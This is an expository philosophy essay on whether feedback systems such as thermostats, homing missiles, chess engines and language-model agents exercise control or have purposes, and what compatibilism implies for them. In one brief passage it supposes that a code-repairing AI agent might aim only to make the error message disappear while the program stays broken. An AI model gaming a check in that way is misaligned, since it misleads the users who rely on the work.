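# Whether Machines Such as Guided Missiles and Chess Engines Exercise Control, and What Compatibilism Implies for Artificial Systems

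## How a guided missile and a chess engine work, and what is asked about them

Control means bringing something into a wanted state and keeping it there by acting on information about it. Agency is the capacity to act, as distinct from merely being moved. A homing missile seems to exercise control, since it changes course when its target does. A chess engine, a program that plays chess, seems to have some agency, since it compares moves before it plays one. Philosophers disagree about both machines, and much of the disagreement is about the word "wanted", which engineers can usually ignore. The crew of a missile want it to hit, but accounts of control differ on whether the missile itself must want anything to count as controlling its flight.

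The question matters to the theory of free will because human beings are physical systems too. If natural law determines what a person does as fully as it determines what a program does, then people do not differ from programs by being exempt from natural law. Compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist even if natural law determines what people do, must identify some other feature that distinguishes people, and we can then ask whether a machine has that feature.

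### The feedback loop

Lecture notes from the University of Illinois introduce control with the example of a thermostat, which keeps a house at a chosen temperature, called the set point, even as doors open and the weather changes. A sensor measures the current temperature, and a controller subtracts it from the set point. The difference, called the error, determines whether the furnace runs. The sensor then measures the warmed air, and the loop repeats. Feedback means using the measured result of one action to correct the next.

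The simplest thermostats can only turn the heat fully on or off, so the temperature swings a little around the set point instead of settling there. They also respond to a fall in temperature in the same way whether an open door or a cold night caused it, which is why they cope with disturbances their designers never listed.

Some arithmetic makes the gain visible. Suppose a vehicle should fly along a straight line while a steady crosswind pushes it 10 m further off the line at every step. With no correction the pushes add up, and after ten steps the vehicle is 100 m off. Now give it a sensor and a rudder that removes half of the observed error at each step, before the next push arrives. If e(t) is the error in metres after step t, then

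e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + 10

Starting from zero, the error grows to 10, 15, 17.5 and then 18.75 m, and reaches 19.98 m after ten steps. It settles at 20 m because the rudder then removes half the error, or 10 m, and the wind adds 10 m back.

Even a stronger rudder of the same kind would not eliminate the error. If the correction removes a fraction k of the error, the error settles at 10/k. A rudder that removes nine tenths still leaves about 11 m, and one that removes all of it leaves 10 m, because the rudder can correct only an error that already exists. Designers remove a steady offset by adding a second correction that grows with the sum of past errors. Too much correction is worse than too little, because the errors can grow instead of settling. With k at 2.5, the rudder throws the vehicle across the line each time, and the errors run 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 and keep growing. So a machine can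 have feedback and still fail to control anything, because control, as defined, requires reaching the wanted state as well as having a feedback loop.

### From the bullet to the homing missile

A rifle bullet has no feedback loop. Its flight is ballistic, meaning that nothing can correct it once it has begun. The marksman can allow for the wind, but only before the shot. An unguided rocket flies the same way. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on homing missiles, likens such a rocket to an arrow or a cannon ball, in that gusts and aiming errors directly affect how far it misses.

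A guided missile can change its path after launch, using a mechanism such as movable fins or side thrusters. Missiles differ in where the steering information comes from and in whether a person or the missile itself works out the corrections. In some systems a human operator follows the flight and sends corrections by radio, which the missile carries out. Long-range missiles with inertial guidance measure their own motion and steer towards fixed coordinates on the ground. They get no feedback about the target, so they cannot adjust if it moves.

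Homing missiles carry a sensor that detects the target. Palumbo classifies them by the source of the energy they detect. A passive seeker detects heat or stray radio waves that the target gives off. A semi-active seeker detects the reflection of a beam that someone else points at the target, so the source of the beam largely determines which target the missile pursues. An active seeker has its own transmitter, and Palumbo calls such a missile self-sufficient and autonomous after it has locked on, meaning only that it needs no more signals from outside. Before launch, a weapon control system has already determined that the object is a threat and that the missile can reach it.

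On board the missile, one program estimates the target's position and movement from noisy measurements, a second, called the guidance law, works out the direction in which the missile should travel, and an autopilot moves the fins. One of the oldest and most common guidance laws is proportional navigation. *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) derives it from the geometry of a collision. If the line of sight from missile to target keeps a constant direction while the distance shrinks, the two will meet. The missile therefore accelerates sideways in proportion to how fast that line is turning, which brings the turning towards zero.

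The set point of this loop is zero rotation, whether the target is a bomber or a decoy. Anyone who says that the missile "wants" to destroy an aircraft therefore has to find that want elsewhere in the machine or in the people who built and fired it, or explain why the loop is enough. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the missile can tolerate sensor errors and unpredicted turns by the target because it keeps repeating the measurement. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett uses this difference between a guided missile and a bullet to explain what control is.

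Proportional navigation puts the missile on a collision course toward where the target will be, so the missile does more than chase. To that extent the guidance is anticipatory, although it doesn't involve laying out two possible courses and choosing between them.

### How a chess engine picks a move

A chess engine lays out alternatives. Before it plays a move, it works through possible moves and replies on a board in its memory, which is called search. Suppose the engine has two legal moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Each resulting position has a number, and higher numbers are better for the engine.

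| Engine's move | Value after each reply | Value if the opponent replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 or +3 | −1 |
| B | +1 or 0 | 0 |

The engine plays B, which guarantees at least 0, because an opponent who plays well will answer A with the reply worth −1. It does so even though A has the highest possible value, +3, and the better average. This is the minimax rule, which selects the move whose minimum value is highest, on the assumption that the opponent will minimise the value. In a deeper tree, the engine applies the same rule level by level, from the last positions back to the present one.

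The engine can reach this answer without examining every position. Suppose it examines B first and finds that B is worth 0. If it then examines A and finds the reply worth −1, A can be worth at most −1, whatever the other reply is worth, so the engine can drop A without examining the +3. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, always leads to the same choice as full minimax. How much work it saves depends on the order in which the engine examines the moves. If it had started with A, it would have had to examine all four positions.

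Savings of this kind matter because the tree grows so fast. With thirty legal moves at every turn, two moves by each player already make 810,000 lines of play. A search that cannot reach checkmate has to stop earlier and score the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a numerical value. The +3 and the −1 in the table came from such a rule. Minimax only passes these values up the tree, so the evaluation function limits how well the engine plays, except to the extent that looking further ahead makes up for the function's flaws.

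For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, assigning numbers to the ideas of strong players. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes how the best-known free engine began to move away from this in 2020, when it gained a neural network, a program whose many internal numbers come from training on examples. The developers trained the network on values that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions. The network took over evaluation, and alpha-beta search used the values as before. Version 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation. According to its developers, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware and is stronger than any human even on old machines. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, dropped a second, smaller network used since version 16.1. It was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, which the developers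 rescored with a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

Leela searches differently. The Leela Chess Zero documentation describes a network with three outputs: the likely result of the game, a probability for each legal move, and an estimate of how long the game will last. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree unevenly, returning most often to the branches that look most promising given the move probabilities and the values found so far. Much of the training data comes from games the engine has played against itself. A user can also switch off the search, in which case Leela evaluates a single position and plays the move with the highest probability. Whether the network still looks ahead on its own has to be tested by experiment.

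The programmers of both engines no longer use their own chess judgement to set the values. They choose the network and how to train it, and the training produces the values. A missile's guidance law, by contrast, is an equation that an engineer can write on one line. The engine also differs from the missile in its feedback. It receives no new information from the world while it searches, because no piece has moved. It receives some only when the opponent replies, and then it starts a new search.

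### Determinism and the dispute about free will

A program like Stockfish, running on a single processor, will play the same move every time it is given the same position, settings and search limit. Programmers call such a program deterministic. In philosophy, determinism is a thesis about the whole world. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the thesis that the facts of the past, together with the laws of nature, entail every truth about the future, so that only one future is possible given the actual past. The two senses are independent, since a deterministic program could run in a world where some atoms decay by pure chance.

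Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true, and compatibilism is the view that it can. Neither view implies that determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) presents incompatibilism as the conditional claim that if determinism is true, nobody has ever had free will. Someone who accepts this claim can still believe in free will if they deny determinism. Philosophers call this position libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine.

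Neither view alone settles whether any human being has free will, or whether any machine does. Compatibilism removes one objection to calling a chess engine free, namely that its program fixes its moves, but it does not show that the engine is free. A thermostat is as deterministic as the engine, and no compatibilist has to call it free for that reason. For a compatibilist, whether a machine is free depends on further positive conditions, which differ widely from one compatibilist to another.

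The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) presents incompatibilists' two main arguments. The first holds that an agent controls an action only if she can select among alternatives, and that determinism leaves her only one future. The second holds that she controls it only if she is its ultimate source, and that under determinism sufficient causes of it existed before her birth. In both arguments, "control" means something much stronger than what a thermostat has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Compatibilism* cites the philosopher Randolph Clarke, who explains free will itself as a type of control over one's behaviour. Much of the confusion about missiles comes from switching between the engineer's sense of "control" and the incompatibilist's.

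Compatibilism is the majority view among academic philosophers. PhilPapers' *Free will* reports that 1,758 people answered the question on free will in the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, and that 59.16% of them accepted compatibilism or leaned towards it. Libertarianism drew 18.83% and the view that there is no free will 11.21%. In a comparable group of departments, the compatibilist share rose from 59.08% in 2009 to 62.81% in 2020. Only 23% of the philosophers whom the organisers approached completed the survey, so the percentages are less precise than two decimal places suggest. The question did not mention machines.

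### Six cases and four questions

Six cases cover the range from a thing that plainly controls nothing to one that most people credit with free will.

| Case | Feedback while it works | Compares alternatives first | Where its goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | None | No | The marksman's aim |
| Thermostat | Room temperature | No | The householder's setting |
| Homing missile | Direction of the target | No | Designers and launch crew |
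| Chess engine | The opponent's moves | Yes, by search | The rules of chess and the evaluation function |
| Language-model agent | Results of its own steps | It can | The user's task, and training |
| Human adult | The senses | Yes | Disputed |

The fifth case is a language-model agent, in which a large language model chooses successive actions in pursuit of a task. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the model may write a command that runs the program, receive the error message as new text, write a change, and run the program again. This is a feedback loop whose goal is given in an ordinary sentence. The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, classes chess computers as "weak" artificial intelligence (AI) because they keep to a fixed task, and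 counts chatbots that can converse on many subjects as a step towards strong AI.

About each case one can ask four things, and a good deal of the literature becomes easier to follow once they are apart.

*Does it control anything?* The thermostat controls the temperature of a room, at least in the engineer's sense, while the bullet controls nothing. For the chess engine, the answer is less obvious than its strength suggests, because we first have to say what it keeps in a wanted state. The result of the game is a better candidate than the position on the board, which the opponent changes at every other move.

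*Does it act?* A system can have control in the engineer's sense without acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts picking up a cup of coffee, which a person does, with the beating of her heart, which happens to her. Feedback regulates the heart precisely, so something other than a working feedback loop must distinguish the two, unless we count the heart's regulation as a small action of its own. List looks for the difference in beliefs and desires. On this view, an agent pursues goals on the basis of how it represents the world and the state it aims to bring about.

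One question about these machines is whether they could have done otherwise. In *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist David McAllester argues that a chess program has options even though a deterministic calculation picks among them, since "could move the pawn" need mean only that the rules allow it. A reader objected in the comments that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it also might go in several directions. Whoever is right, the ability to do otherwise is separate from control, because a missile steers just as well if there is only one thing it could have done at each instant.

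*Is it responsible?* This is the most demanding of the four questions, and it concerns whether blame or praise would be appropriate. A sleepwalker uses feedback to keep his balance, but List observes that judges do not attribute the harm he causes to his free will. List treats intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control as three separate conditions that together suffice for free will, and he notes that many people consider free will a precondition of moral responsibility. His notion of causal control is stricter than the kind a thermostat has, because it requires that the agent's own beliefs and desires make the difference to what happens. The philosopher John Martin Fischer is one of several compatibilists who deny that responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise. On their view, the fact that a chess engine could not have played any other move settles the third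 question but does not by itself rule out responsibility.

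## The view that feedback is enough for purpose

Nothing in a missile's feedback loop looks like a want, but one reply is that a purpose requires only the loop. This idea came from the wartime work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device had to predict from tracking data where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994) traces how Wiener extended his model from the enemy pilot to the gunner, and then to human beings in general.

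The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth wrote up the idea with Wiener and Bigelow in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* argues that some machines are purposeful in themselves, and that one classification of behaviour covers both machines and animals.

### Four divisions of behaviour

The classification leaves out what happens inside the object. An input is any outside event that modifies the object, an output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and behaviour is any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. Whether the object is made of protein or metal makes no difference, so a cat and a torpedo can fall into the same class.

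Rosenblueth and colleagues first distinguish active from passive behaviour by the source of the energy. An active object supplies the energy of its own output, though it may have stored that energy earlier. A thrown stone is passive because the thrower supplied all the energy of its flight. A soaring bird also counts as passive, since it only uses energy that stays outside it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. The paper acknowledges that "may be interpreted" is vague and relies on examples to clarify it. A roulette wheel is a machine designed to behave randomly. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but it does not run towards a final condition.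 People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun works just as well when fired at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself, and we would say it had broken down if it moved at random.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" then divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. The paper holds that all purposeful behaviour needs such signals at some time, yet, oddly, it also recognises purposeful behaviour without feedback. The difference is when the signals arrive. A frog sees the fly before it strikes, but the strike is too fast for anything the frog sees on the way to correct it. The torpedo corrects its course as it goes. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour with continuing feedback.

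Finally, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides teleological behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, without prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes a still higher order. The paper suggests that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may partly separate humans from other mammals. A missile that uses proportional navigation also counts as predictive, whether or not anything inside it represents the target's future position.

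"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also discusses how feedback fails. A machine that corrects too hard swings more and more widely, like the rudder in the earlier arithmetic. When patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings in a similar way and the water spills. From this resemblance, the paper conjectures that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The conjecture rests only on an analogy, but it shows why the authors thought a single vocabulary for nerves and machines would be useful.

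### Purpose without a cause in the future

Scientists distrusted talk of purposes because it seemed to make later events cause earlier ones. Researchers at Duke University describe how a future goal seems to direct what a cell or a homing torpedo does now.

Feedback explains how the torpedo can pursue a ship without its turns being caused by a later collision, which may never happen. The torpedo turns left because sound from the ship is reaching it from the left, so its current error directs it. Rosenblueth and colleagues conclude that teleology is not opposed to determinism. A purposeful machine can be as deterministic as a purposeless one, so purpose is no reason to look for gaps in natural law.

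This view helps compatibilists, although the authors were not defending a theory of free will and set aside the general question of causality and determinism. Anyone who wants to show that human purposes fit into a deterministic world can point to a machine whose purposes, if it has any, plainly do. Critics dispute whether such a machine has purposes at all.

### The exchange with Richard Taylor

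In October 1950 *Philosophy of Science* printed an attack by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. Some of the attack concerned definitions. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) notes that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. A lamp post in a busy street would be an example. Taylor also notes that the authors never define "correlation", and he takes it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a definite correlation is easy to find. A torpedo that sinks a ship ends up in a definite relation to the hull, and its fragments then stand in a definite relation to the seabed.

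Taylor thought it difficult to pick out the goal of any lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. On his view, we take a torpedo's goal to be the ship's hull and not the seabed because we interpret its path using our knowledge of what torpedoes are for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Richard Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. One of their replies, which Gary Cziko quotes in *The Things We Do*, uses the example of a car chasing a man. Our analysis of what the car is doing need not change much if we learn that mechanical controls are steering it and not a driver. Another reply addresses the objection that a machine's purposes are only borrowed from its designer. As Tugby (2024) recounts in *The property of goal-directedness*, they pointed out that a weapon might, against its designer's intentions,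 be organised so as to kill innocent people. If a machine's goal can differ from the goal its designer had in mind, it cannot simply be the designer's goal. This seems right, but it does not tell an observer how to find out which goal the machine has.

In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties, but he argued that purpose requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He used both words broadly. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that an agent does not have to watch his own behaviour to find out what his purpose is. This is a difficulty for the 1943 paper, which bases the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity and then proposes to study purpose from the outside. Taylor also observed that the thesis was not new, since the philosopher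 Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a very similar one in 1917, with the thermostat among the examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry had provisionally defined purpose by an action's agreement with what the agent expects, which is closer to Taylor's view than to Wiener's.

### Missing targets and rival goals

Suppose a crew fires a homing torpedo into an empty sea. It runs in circles, listening, until its battery is flat. It seems to be looking for a ship. But the 1943 account requires signals from the goal, and there is no ship to send any, so the torpedo cannot be in a feedback relation with one.

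In 1963, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the general problem against accounts that identify a system's goal from its record of reaching it. On these accounts, as Tugby explains, a system cannot have a goal that it rarely or never reaches. They also imply that a machine that swings ever more widely around its target has no goal, although this machine was one of the original examples of feedback.

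Dropping the requirement of success leads to Scheffler's other problem. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out, its behaviour fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. An observer could determine which goal the cat has by asking what it intends, but an account meant to explain purpose without appealing to intentions cannot do so.

The obvious repair is to ask what would have happened. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have caught it, chasing it if necessary, and if a ship had been in range, the torpedo would have hit it. Tugby thinks this is probably the best option for such accounts, but he collects counterexamples to it. If the owner would have put down some salmon just as the mouse appeared, the cat would have left the mouse alone, although it had been waiting for one. The repair also gives the cat too many goals, since it would have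 gone after a bowl of cream as well. We might add that nothing must get in the way, but if that covers anything that could stop the cat from catching the mouse, the analysis becomes trivial, because anything would reach a goal if nothing stopped it.

Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power of certain complex systems, one that we cannot analyse into anything simpler. A torpedo can have the power to home in on ships without ever meeting one, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. This explains how a system can be goal-directed even when there is no target. But it makes purpose basic again, and the feedback account was attractive because it explained purpose by something simpler.

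### The marble in the bowl

The opposite worry is that the account includes too much. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom, whichever direction it is pushed from. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses the marble against a later, more careful version of the feedback view, which the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel developed.

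On that version, a goal-directed system is plastic and persistent. It is plastic if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, mentions Sommerhoff's example of a rat that has learned to run through a maze to food and swims there when the maze is flooded. A system is persistent if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the outcome. The thermostat and the missile have both properties, but so does the marble. Nagel admitted this and added that if every process that restores an equilibrium counted as goal-directed, the term would distinguish nothing. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, observes that one can state even classical mechanics in teleological language and that its results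 about stability resemble persistence, so physics offers little help in separating goal-directed systems from others.

Following Sommerhoff, Nagel therefore added that the variables of the system must be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Specifying which variables he meant took several attempts. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band meets the condition, because temperature alters the length of the band. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet meets it. If the disturbing force must be independent of the restoring force, genuine cases fail, since a system that works well matches the restoring force to the disturbing force.

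Nagel's later formula allows for this. It requires the disturbing and restoring variables to be independent, apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The thermostat also meets the condition, because with its wire cut, the furnace can be on or off at any room temperature. So does the missile, because with its autopilot disconnected, the fins can take any angle however fast the line of sight turns. The marble fails, because the laws of nature and the shape of the bowl fix how strongly gravity draws it back from each position, and there is no connection that could be removed to make the two independent.

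Bedau replies that one can always break the bowl, after which the restoring force no longer balances the push. This reply may be too hasty, because the arms of the unhitched governor can still spread to any angle, whereas a marble on a flat table has no restoring force left to vary. But Nagel's formula still seems too broad. When rain raises the level of a lake, more water runs out over the lip of the outlet, and the level falls back. If a pump replaced the outlet, any outflow would be compatible with any level. The lake therefore satisfies the formula, though hardly anyone would say that it aims at its level.

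The 1943 classification can also exclude the marble by calling it passive, because the push that moves it up the side also supplies the energy for its return. The same rule excludes the lake. Unfortunately, it also excludes a hawk that soars towards its prey, and it might not exclude the more elaborate pendulums with a powered electromagnet that Bedau describes.

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its return does nobody any good. If the same marble and bowl were part of an animal's organ of balance, or were used to check whether a table is level, they would serve a goal even though they moved in the same way. He treats value only as a necessary condition for purpose, and he allows the benefit to go to a machine's users, so the missile can still have a purpose. Hans Jonas, who objected that a torpedo has no needs, would have been less willing to accept this. If Bedau is right, studying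 a thing's motion alone cannot establish that it has a purpose.

### Powers's test

William Powers, an American control theorist, gave psychologists an experimental way to find out what a system is controlling. Powers (1978) places his work between that of B. F. Skinner, who held that a mechanism seems alive and spontaneous only because outside forces act on it, and that of Abraham Maslow, who wrote of "metamotivations" in people whose basic needs are met. Powers kept the idea of inner purposes but treated purposive systems as control systems.

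The experimenter guesses which quantity the system controls and calculates how far a given disturbance would shift that quantity if nothing opposed it. Then she applies the disturbance and measures the actual shift. If the shift is about as large as she predicted, the guess was wrong. If it is much smaller, she checks whether the system's own action cancelled the disturbance, and whether the cancelling stops when the system can no longer sense the quantity.

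Powers liked to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter holds one free end, and a volunteer who has privately decided to keep the knot above a dot on the table holds the other. With identical bands, the knot sits halfway between the two hands. Suppose the experimenter moves her hand 10 cm to the left, which by itself would shift the knot 5 cm, but the knot shifts only 0.5 cm. The volunteer's hand must then have moved 9 cm to the right, since (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5, cancelling nine tenths of the expected shift. The volunteer is evidently not trying to keep her hand still or her band at a constant length, because both have changed by several centimetres. The experimenter can find out whether the volunteer is holding the knot over the dot or over that part of the table by sliding the dot away and seeing whether the knot follows.

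This helps solve Scheffler's problem of rival goals, because it involves interfering with the machine instead of only watching it. If someone warms a thermostat's sensor with a candle, the furnace stays off while the room gets cold. The thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the two agree. If a heat-seeking missile turns smoothly from an aircraft to a flare, it was never controlling its distance from aircraft as such. A missing target is also less of a problem, since an engineer can feed artificial signals to a torpedo on a bench and see what it steers towards.

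Even so, some rival descriptions of the goal survive. If a missile closes at constant speed V on a target at distance R, and the line of sight turns at a small rate ω, the missile will miss by about R²ω/V unless it corrects its course. The miss is zero exactly when the line of sight is not turning. Any disturbance therefore affects both, and correcting it supports two descriptions of the missile's goal: hitting the target and keeping the angle of the line of sight constant.

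The marble in the bowl also comes back. If we predict the effect of a push without taking the bowl into account, the marble moves less than we predicted and passes the first part of the test. If we include the bowl, it moves as far as we predicted and fails. But the thermostat would also fail if we included its wiring in the prediction. The requirement of sensing therefore has to separate them, since a thermostat has a sensor that we can cover and a marble does not. So the account needs a definition of a sensor, or of a signal, that does not already assume a purpose, and the 1943 paper does not supply one. Taylor's objection also remains unanswered. Powers's test can show which quantity a system keeps steady, but someone who thinks purpose requires desire and belief will say that keeping a quantity steady is not the same as wanting it steady.

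### The verdict on the six cases

| Case | Place in the classification | Purposeful? |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | Passive, like a thrown stone | No |
| Thermostat | With its furnace, active, with feedback but no prediction | Yes |
| Homing missile | Active, with feedback and prediction | Yes |
| Chess engine | Predictive, but with little feedback | Unclear |
| Language-model agent | Feedback whenever it checks its results | Yes, on such tasks |
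| Human adult | Feedback and high orders of prediction | Yes |

The chess engine is a difficult case for this view because most of its work is search, which runs without feedback from the board. The classification treats prediction as a refinement of feedback, so it has no proper place for a machine that predicts a great deal and corrects little. The same problem arises with the classification's own examples, since nobody can correct a stone after throwing it. One could say that each move resembles a throw, and that feedback enters over the whole game as the engine responds to its opponent's moves.

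A chess engine tries to make its evaluation of the position as high as possible, rather than keeping it steady. It plays to recover if we remove one of its pawns, but if we give it an extra pawn, it does not give the pawn back in the way that a thermostat lets an overheated room cool. Checkmate could serve as the final condition, but the engine usually chooses its move by comparing branches, without measuring how far it is from mate. On the feedback view, the engine counts as purposeful only if we stretch "error" to cover any result that could have been better.

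A language-model agent repairing a faulty program fits the view much better, because each error message is a signal from the goal. When the same model writes an answer and never checks it, it is more like the frog. Rival goals are a difficulty here, since the agent may be trying to make the program work or only to make the error message disappear. To tell which, an observer would need a case in which the message disappears but the program still doesn't work.

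On this view, human beings differ from the missile only in degree, mainly in how far ahead they can predict. The view has no bearing on whether a person or a torpedo could have done otherwise or deserves blame.

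## Dennett's view that control is real and comes in degrees

Daniel Dennett accepted that people differ from missiles only in degree. He built a theory of free will on that idea because he thought the difference was enormous and was the one people care about. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), a lecture published by Amherst College, he describes free will as an especially powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. In his view, people could have this ability whether or not determinism is true.

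### Causing and controlling

The lecture distinguishes causation from control, as does "Herding Cats and Free Will Inflation", which Tufts University lists as a talk Dennett gave in Chicago in February 2020. A marksman causes a bullet's entire path, but he stops controlling the bullet when it leaves the muzzle. A guided missile also flies because someone decided to launch it, but a person or something on board can still correct its course. Both flights may be equally deterministic, so determinism cannot be why the marksman loses control of the bullet.

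An agent can control something without supplying most of the causes of its behavior. A helmsman supplies almost none of the force that drives a ship and has no influence on the current. He controls the ship's heading because he can make small changes that depend on where the ship is going and where he wants it to go.

### The definition in *Elbow Room*

Dennett gives his fullest account of control in *Elbow Room* (1984), where he proposes that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Russell (2005) explains in *Pessimists, Pollyannas, and the New Compatibilism* that A must have desires about B's states, and B must have several states it can be in. In Dennett's example, a good aeroplane pilot anticipates what the plane will do and leaves herself a margin for error, which is the "elbow room" of the title.

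The word "normal" keeps the standard reasonable, since a pilot's inability to make an airliner hover does not count against her control of it. Within the normal range, control can be more or less complete. Suppose a room's temperature normally varies between 5 and 30 °C over the year. On a day when the unheated room would be at 12 °C and the furnace can add up to 15 degrees, the thermostat can bring the room to any temperature from 12 to 27 °C. That covers 15 of the 25 degrees in the normal range, but the thermostat cannot cool the room to 10 °C. A missile's control is limited by how tightly it can turn. If it flies at 900 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 300 metres per second squared, its tightest turn has a radius of 900²/300, or 2,700 m. It cannot hit a target inside that curve unless it has time to come round again.

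The word "can" is harder to define. The computer scientist John McCarthy complained in a draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) that Dennett was never concrete enough about it. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had proposed a definition in 1969 for linked automata, devices that move from state to state and exchange signals. One automaton can put another into a given state if some sequence of signals on its output lines would do so, even if it will actually send a different sequence. This definition gives the right result for the marksman, who can't steer the bullet after the shot because nothing he does reaches it. But control also requires being able to find the right signals. A burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination "can" open it in McCarthy's sense, because some sequence of turns would work, but he doesn't control the lock.

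Dennett's definition does not mention feedback. On a still day, a good marksman can hit whichever ring of the target he wants, so by the definition he seems to control where the bullet lands. Later in the book, Russell reports, Dennett adds a feedback requirement, that a controller must receive signals from the thing it controls. The two claims are consistent if we ask when the control takes place. The marksman controls the rifle until he fires, using what he sees through the sights. He settles in advance where the bullet lands only to the extent that nothing unforeseen happens to it on the way.

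The chess engine raises a question about the word "whichever" in the definition. The engine wants to win, so to speak, and against a human opponent it nearly always can. But that is its only want, and the missile also has only one. If the definition covers only the wants that a controller actually has, a device with a single want that it always satisfies would have complete control, and "whichever" would add nothing. If it also covers wants that the controller might have had, the missile would not meet it, because nothing in its guidance could make it aim to miss. The thermostat meets it more easily because its set point can vary, although it is the householder who changes the set point.

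It is probably best to treat this as a matter of degree too. The more states a controller can both want and bring about, the more control it has. On this view, the missile has a little control, while a pilot who can attack, turn back or land somewhere else has a great deal.

The definition has one advantage over the feedback view for the engine, since it does not require the controller to keep anything steady. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, calls it a common misunderstanding that control aims at constant values, since even standard feedback mechanisms do not hold their variables constant. An engine that drives a game towards checkmate can therefore count as controlling it, even though the value of its position keeps changing.

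### What a machine could want

Without the word "wants", it is hard to say which part of a feedback loop is the controller. Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, argued that the answer depends on one's point of view. The thermostat switches the heating, but the room's temperature switches the thermostat, and the heating partly determines that temperature. He concluded that the heating system at least partly controls the thermostat.

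If a controller must have wants, the symmetry between the thermostat and the furnace disappears, because the thermostat has a setting for the room's temperature but the furnace has no setting for the thermostat's state. A strict reader could reply that a setting is not a want. On that reading, only the householder wants the room warm, and she controls its temperature with the thermostat, much as she might control a nail with a hammer.

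Dennett did not need to be so strict about what counts as wanting something. According to his theory of the intentional stance, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming it has them. On this view, the chess engine can want to win, and the thermostat may want a warm room in a very thin sense. Someone who rejects the theory can keep Dennett's definition of control, but will have to reclassify most machines as instruments that people use to exercise control.

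### Does the past control us?

Dennett thought it was confused to describe determinism as the past controlling us. According to Russell, he argued that this description treats the past, or nature, as a person. The past has no desires, and it receives no feedback from us. If someone turns left today instead of right, nothing in 1900 can steer her back.

Even something in the present can guide behaviour without controlling it. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes dung beetles that use polarised light in the sky to travel away from a dung pile. The chapter holds that the light directs the beetle and, citing Dennett, that we need not attribute desires or intentions to the light. By Dennett's definition, the light does not control the beetle, because nothing in the sky changes if the beetle goes off course.

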